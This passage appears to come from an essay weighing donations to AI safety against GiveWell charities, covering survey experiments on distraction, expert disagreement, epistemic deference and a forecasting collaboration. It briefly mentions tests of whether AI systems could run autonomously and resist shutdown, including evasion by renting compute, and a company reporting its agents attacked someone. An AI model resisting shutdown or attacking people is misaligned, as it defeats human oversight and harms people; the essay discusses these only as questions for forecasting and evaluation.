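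Their reply about investment is less convincing than the rest. The founders of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, set out to build safe AI partly because they were worried about the dangers. If those worries helped create OpenAI, they also contributed to the investment boom that followed. The California examples show that lawmakers didn't ignore present harms, but they don't show whether lawmakers would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

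### What the survey experiments found

The best direct evidence on distraction is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

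All the participants then rated various outcomes. Across the studies, the questions covered whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

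One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study rules out a fall of 0.42 points but not one of about 0.15.

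So a handful of headlines probably has little effect of this kind, at least right after people read them, though years of news coverage could have a different effect. More important for a donor, participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas foundations have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time. The experiments didn't test how people divide either one. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

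Warnings of extinction may also have less influence than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy foundation, argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract the public much, but donations that fund it may also achieve little.

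### Competition for the same money

Money spent on AI safety can't also buy malaria nets. A donor choosing between the two doesn't need to count this as a separate objection, because the worked example already compares the gift with what the same money would achieve through GiveWell's programs.

For someone who raises money for AI safety, or who wants to know whether the movement has done good overall, the answer depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a fraction *d* of it would have gone to GiveWell's programs and the rest would have done no good, the break-even P is *d* × 0.25%. If a fifth would have gone to those programs, the break-even P is 0.05%.

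Spending totals give only a rough idea of *d*. By Longterm Wiki's count, Coefficient Giving has spent $336 million on AI safety since 2014. It has committed far more to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028, so AI safety clearly hasn't crowded global health out of its budget. But at $5,000 a life, $336 million could have saved about 67,000 people, and Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell, might well have spent much of it that way. Other AI safety funding probably would never have gone to bed nets. For example, Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already supported SI in 2011.

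Karnofsky's career shows how the competition can work inside the movement. Patel reminded him that in 2014 he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but not how to improve the far future. By the time of the interview, he described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine "fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth made up for them. If each costs $5 million, the nine failures use money that could have saved 9,000 lives through GiveWell. Karnofsky would reply that the tenth could be worth far more, but if it isn't, children will have gone without bed nets for no greater benefit.

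But he did not want a single moral theory to decide everything. He imagines his different moral views as friends who have to reach a deal, and he prefers actions that are very good according to one view and not too bad according to the others. This suggests that a donor should split her budget among global health, animal welfare and AI safety, rather than give it all to one cause because of a large number such as 10⁵² future lives. By her own estimate, she would then do less good in expectation. If she thinks AI safety does four times as much good per dollar as bed nets, dividing her money equally between the two does an average of 2.5 times as much.

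Concern about AI could also bring money to other causes. Longterm Wiki's lower estimate for donors connected with Anthropic is $27 billion. If a twentieth of that went to GiveWell's programs, they would receive $1.35 billion, about four times what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety. But the money would come from selling advanced AI, so a critic who thinks Anthropic has brought a catastrophe closer would have to subtract that harm from the lives saved.

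## How to judge an argument one cannot check

Few donors can test a model of self-improving AI or a theorem about power-seeking. In 2010, two years before he listed his nine premises, Kruel asked LessWrong's readers how someone in that position should decide whether to believe SI. He could follow much of the reasoning but couldn't tell how far to trust it. SI's claims supported one another, but he pointed out that fiction can be consistent too. He knew of no peer review or outside body that had examined the claims, yet people were giving SI considerable sums. He also wondered why others who knew the ideas, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, weren't using all their influence to warn the world.

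Kruel wasn't hostile to SI and said in the discussion that he donated to it. Yudkowsky answered that a donor should give everything to the cause with the highest expected value per dollar, but that rule doesn't help a donor who can't estimate the probabilities. Another supporter thought SI would very likely fail but gave anyway because he saw almost nobody else working on the problem.

Well-informed people's lack of alarm is some evidence against a danger, but only if they have looked at the argument for it. An AI researcher's calm is almost no evidence if they have never heard the argument. Hanson's calm counts for more because he had debated Yudkowsky and still disagreed.

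### Being told to read more

In 2012 Scott Alexander, known as Yvain on LessWrong, asked in the comments on *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* whether Kruel had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and AI. Kruel had read perhaps 30 of the essays. He thought the rest would take him half a year, and asked whether people without that much time had to stay out of the discussion.

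Alexander replied that such a demand is sometimes unfair and sometimes reasonable. A believer who tells an atheist to read every theologian since Augustine before arguing against God is unfair. This is called the "courtier's reply", after an imaginary courtier who insists that people study the literature on imperial clothing before saying the emperor is naked. But a neurosurgeon can reasonably ignore advice on technique from someone who has never opened a medical textbook. Alexander wasn't sure what made the difference, or which case Kruel's was closer to.

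The main difference is probably that people who know no surgery can still count how many of the surgeon's patients recover. This gives them evidence that a surgical education teaches something true, even though they can't follow it. Nobody outside theology can check a theologian's results in the same way, and most of the books on the reading list assume what the atheist disputes. It also helps if the expert can name the chapter that answers the objection. An engineer in the same discussion said he used to tell colleagues to read his project's whole wiki, but now sent them a link to the page that dealt with their problem.

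By both tests, the demand on Kruel was closer to the courtier's. SI had no track record comparable to a doctor's results with patients. When Kruel asked which essays had changed Alexander's mind, Alexander looked through the list and was surprised to find none that seemed likely to have done so directly. He suggested that he may have been swayed partly by realizing that the author was very smart and believed in the danger. Kruel also cited a survey of LessWrong's users in which 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome existential risk. The rest did not necessarily dismiss the risk, and one commenter who hadn't ranked AI first said he did not share Kruel's attitude.

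Critics were also held to a different standard from donors, since nobody had to read the Sequences before sending SI money. If rejecting the argument takes half a year of reading, accepting it should too. In his 2010 post, Kruel had asked how many of SI's supporters could analyze the reasoning that had led them to support it.

Advocates can now point critics to Carlsmith's report, which presents the case in one document with numbered premises. A critic can say which premise she rejects without first learning a whole worldview.

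### Asking the experts

A layman who can't judge an argument can ask people with more training. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the questions Kruel sent to AI researchers and other academics from 2011 to 2013. Kruel asked them, among other things, by what years they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely humans were to go extinct within a century as a result.

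By 2012 Kruel had written to more than 400 people. Many told him that his fears came from ignorance and that he should come back when he knew enough to ask intelligent questions. One called SI's people very bright adults who had never quite outgrown science fiction. So the experts were also giving Kruel the courtier's reply, and neither a reading list nor an insult about science fiction is an argument.

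Some researchers did answer in detail, but readers drew opposite conclusions from their answers. A reader who already has a firm view of the danger can fit almost any answer into it. The research institute IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* presented two of the interviews as helping to dispel concerns. On LessWrong, one reader found a round of answers depressing because the experts seemed to miss the point of the questions. Another replied that it was great news that experts expected things to be fine. A third said that depended on whether the experts were right, since people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it.

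Kruel also asked people what they would do with $100,000 that they had to give to charity. This is a better question for a donor, because it covers *f* and the quality of the charity as well as P. The mathematician John Baez was a good person to ask, because he had interviewed Yudkowsky, read most of SI's publications, and been interested in the subject since about 1980. In *John Baez on Charity*, he says that if forced to answer at once he would probably choose Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends doctors to emergencies, because it seemed to achieve its goals and to be open about its finances. He accepted that some organization like SI might do far more good in expectation, but finding one he trusted would take a while, and he hadn't done the work. He also thought that maximizing expected value makes more sense for small, repeatable bets than for a single large one.

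According to *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Greg Egan named the same charity. Kruel complained that most of the people he asked accepted the arguments but kept ignoring them. After Yudkowsky explained why Baez should work on AI instead of the environment, Baez replied "Ably argued!" One commenter presumed that Baez then went back to what he was doing.

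Baez's answer was mostly about trust. A person can think AI is dangerous and still not know which charity would use $100,000 well. But Kruel saw only two possibilities: either the case for AI risk was weak, or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it in 30 years. Kruel himself thought SI deserved some funding but not another $100,000, partly because he believed it didn't disclose how it spent its money. Another user pointed out that American charities have to report their spending in a tax return that anyone can download. Kruel could have checked SI's spending in a few minutes without knowing anything about AI, and a donor can do the same for any charity she is considering.

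### Who counts as an expert

Deferring to experts requires knowing who they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried about a catastrophe. An advocate will say that learning about the problem makes people worried. A skeptic will say that people who are already worried are more likely to learn about it, just as people who have read a lot of theology are more likely to believe in God. The survey results fit both explanations. Giving the same reading to randomly chosen researchers could help separate them, though it might only show that the reading was persuasive.

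AI Impacts describes the same difficulty in notes on its interviews. Everyone it interviewed was concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time trying to reduce it. That made them experts on the evidence but also gave them an incentive to see it as stronger than it was. AI Impacts therefore advises readers to treat the interviews as a collection of evidence for the risk rather than an unbiased review.

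Relying on AI researchers in general doesn't solve the problem, because the question isn't only about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is worried about the danger, says that judging it requires background in several fields. Building language models doesn't teach researchers how governments respond to emergencies or how hard it is to make a virus.

A small panel's answer depends on who gets invited. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put the question to five experts, and three said no. Even people who work on AI safety disagree more than outsiders might think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 of them and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the claim that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

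A donor should still pay attention to other people's judgments, especially if she is more optimistic about a project than everyone else who has looked at it. Suppose 20 funders independently assess a project that would do slight harm. Most see this and decline, but one overestimates the project and pays for it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses how people can guard against this error. A funder can allow for the chance that she is the one who is mistaken, even without talking to the others. But an unpopular project may be a neglected opportunity, so she needs to find out why the others declined.

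### Refusing to be argued into things

Alexander, who had sent Kruel to the Sequences, also defended people who refuse to follow an argument to its conclusion. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of their theories had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

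The reasoning is sound as a matter of probability. Suppose a donor gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, then hears an argument that convinces her. If true claims of this kind come with a convincing argument 90% of the time and false ones only 10% of the time, she should raise her estimate to about 32%. If false claims come with one 60% of the time instead, she should raise it only to about 7%. If true and false claims both come with one 90% of the time, her estimate should stay at 5%, even though the argument convinced her.

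Alexander thinks that for most people, nearly all the time, it's a mistake to act on every argument they can't refute. He notes that doctors are right to ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them, because so many turn out to be wrong. But he is glad that a few people act on such arguments anyway, since only they can discover that something everyone believes is false.

The rule is harder to apply to AI than to ancient history, because there is no equivalent of the history professors to defer to. Experts also sometimes agree on something terrible. A law student commenting on the essay described *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Almost everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Someone who distrusted clever arguments would have been right about sterilization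 when the experts were wrong.

A donor who won't accept AI risk on the basis of clever arguments she can't check should be equally reluctant to dismiss it on that basis. Thorstad's calculations about the value of the future and Bates's about uncertain probabilities are also clever, and most readers can't check them. If she ignores the arguments on both sides, she still needs a starting value of P, which she may have absorbed from the people around her.

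In a 2023 post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he distrusts long chains of reasoning that use fuzzy concepts. A word like "goal" or "power" can mean one thing in the first step and something slightly different in the fourth, so every step can look true even though the conclusion doesn't follow. Grace raises this problem with the term "goal-directed", which describes both a thermostat and a perfect maximizer.

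Sempere also thinks a small, intelligent community has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has worked as hard to find arguments that it isn't. If so, the arguments for the danger would be more numerous and more polished even if the danger were small. Swoboda and colleagues give this some support, having found that the popular press sometimes covered criticism of AI risk extensively but that hardly any scholarly publications developed it rigorously. A donor comparing the two sides in 2023 was therefore to some extent comparing how much work each had done. This is less true now, partly because of Thorstad's papers and Narayanan and Kapoor's essays.

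### Asking for the same proof everywhere

A skeptic can always ask for more evidence. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter objected to Kruel's demand for experimental evidence because nobody would be insane enough to run an experiment that might destroy the world. The objection is partly fair, since people accept that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe without having seen one. But the lack of a safe experiment doesn't make the remaining evidence stronger, and Kruel could reasonably ask for other kinds, such as a successful prediction about existing machines.

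A useful check is to compare what a donor demands of AI safety with what she demands of her other gifts. If she supports political candidates, museums and basic research without ever having seen a measurement of what those gifts achieve, she is inconsistent to reject AI safety only because nobody has measured *f*. A donor who gives only to programs with good trials is applying her usual standard, so GiveWell's comparison is demanding but not unfair.

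In an exchange with Kruel, Alexander made a similar point by comparing AI to an asteroid. He put the chance that unfriendly AI would seriously damage or destroy civilization within a few centuries at about 50%, if nobody did much to stop it. If an asteroid had even a 10% chance of hitting the Earth soon, he said, he would want to know why people weren't building more defenses. Kruel answered that one can't assign 50% to a conjecture merely because there is no evidence either way and then use the size of the disaster to demand action. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path. Someone who accepts the same odds for both dangers should worry about both, but the asteroid comparison doesn't establish the odds for AI.

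### Who gains from the belief

Many critics ask who benefits when people believe in the danger. AI companies may benefit, because a product sounds more impressive if it might take over the world. Funders can also shape what a field believes without anyone lying, because a funder that considers the risk serious will tend to hire and support people who agree. Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the outside money for AI safety, and a researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible might put her own job at risk.

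In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader charge against a group of movements they named "TESCREAL", which includes transhumanism (the wish to improve human beings through technology), effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share many people and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and motivate the race to build AGI. In their view, people who promise that AGI will bring paradise and people who fear it will cause extinction belong to the same tradition, and both distract from the harm existing companies do.

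Skeptics have interests too. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think its products are harmless. Academics who study bias or misinformation compete with AI safety for grants and attention. A critic who has built a reputation on calling AI normal would be embarrassed to change his mind. Ordinary readers also have a reason to resist the donor's argument, because if they accept it they may feel obliged to give away a lot of money. Kruel said he didn't see how anyone could believe the argument and stay sane. Alexander replied that he planned to live a normal life and give a reasonable amount.

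Motives matter when a donor is relying on someone's word. If a company would say its AI was dangerous whether or not it was, the announcement should not change her view. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the AI must be safe because the company gains from saying otherwise, or to treat a lobbyist's denial as evidence of danger. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, as when a company reports that its own agents have attacked someone, although it may expect the news to come out anyway.

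Motives matter much less when a donor can check the argument herself. Anyone can repeat Thorstad's multiplication, so she doesn't need to know who paid him. The origins of transhumanism have no bearing on whether a trained network will resist shutdown, but they are relevant to V, because the 10⁵² future lives in Bostrom's calculation are mostly minds running on computers. If she counts those lives only because people she admires do, she should want to know whether those people have reasons that would persuade someone outside their movement.

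Critics can also easily get cause and effect backwards. Matthews changed his mind about AI risk and now works for a funder of AI safety. A critic can suggest that the job changed his opinion, but Matthews may have taken it because he had already changed his mind.

### Attempts to settle the matter

If the two sides disagree because they haven't listened to each other, enough conversation should bring their views closer. Karger and colleagues saw little sign of this in the 2022 tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive version, which it reported in 2024. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI. The worried group had been recommended by staff at Open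 Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year.

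| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Cost per expected life saved, using the final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | $10,400 |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | $62.50 |

The costs are calculated using the invented *f* of 1% and counting collapse as if it killed everyone. On these figures, skeptics should buy malaria nets and the worried experts should give to AI safety, as they should have before the project began. Estimates changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the discussion. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

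Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to narrow the gap only to about 21.5 points. One reader complained that the criteria were unclear about whether an AI could avoid shutdown just by renting computers from several companies or would have to break into secure ones, which is much harder.

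The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. So the skeptics mostly doubted that the disaster would be so complete and come so soon. If they are right about the timing, Thorstad's case for leaving the problem to later donors is stronger. Many skeptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk would be a high risk.

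The deeper disagreement was about where to start. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. The worried experts also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought a poor guide to the future. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities, and who all know one another's conclusions and rationality, can't go on disagreeing. These participants didn't start with the same probabilities, so his theorem doesn't imply that they should have agreed.

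Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds. This is sensible for any one person, but if everyone waits for their peers, a group can keep its opinion for a long time without anyone checking it.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually convert the participants either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run a study together, which isn't possible when the question is human extinction.

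The more recent *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare what prominent optimists and pessimists had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, instead of bringing the opponents together. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions and much less about morals, as the institute had also found. This helps an outsider understand what the argument is about, but it doesn't show who is right, and guests on one podcast may not represent either side well.

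Funders have also offered prizes for arguments that change their minds, which partly answers Sempere's complaint that too few people look for counterarguments. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that moved its estimates far enough. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, before the contest ended. Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Pope, who later joined Belrose in criticizing counting arguments, won one of the two top prizes, and Bates won a smaller one for his essay on uncertainty.

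The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy didn't announce that any essay had changed its estimate of the risk, and its spending on AI safety rose slightly the following year. That may mean the essays weren't good enough, or that a funder is a poor judge of arguments against its own work. The contest at least brought several serious objections to people who could act on them.

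A donor who can't tell which group is right can average their estimates, weighting each by how much she trusts the group behind it. At the invented *f* of 1%, funding AI safety does as much good as buying nets if she thinks the worried experts' estimate of 20% has about a 1 in 150 chance of being right and otherwise accepts the skeptics' 0.12%. If *f* is only 0.01%, she should buy nets whichever group she believes.
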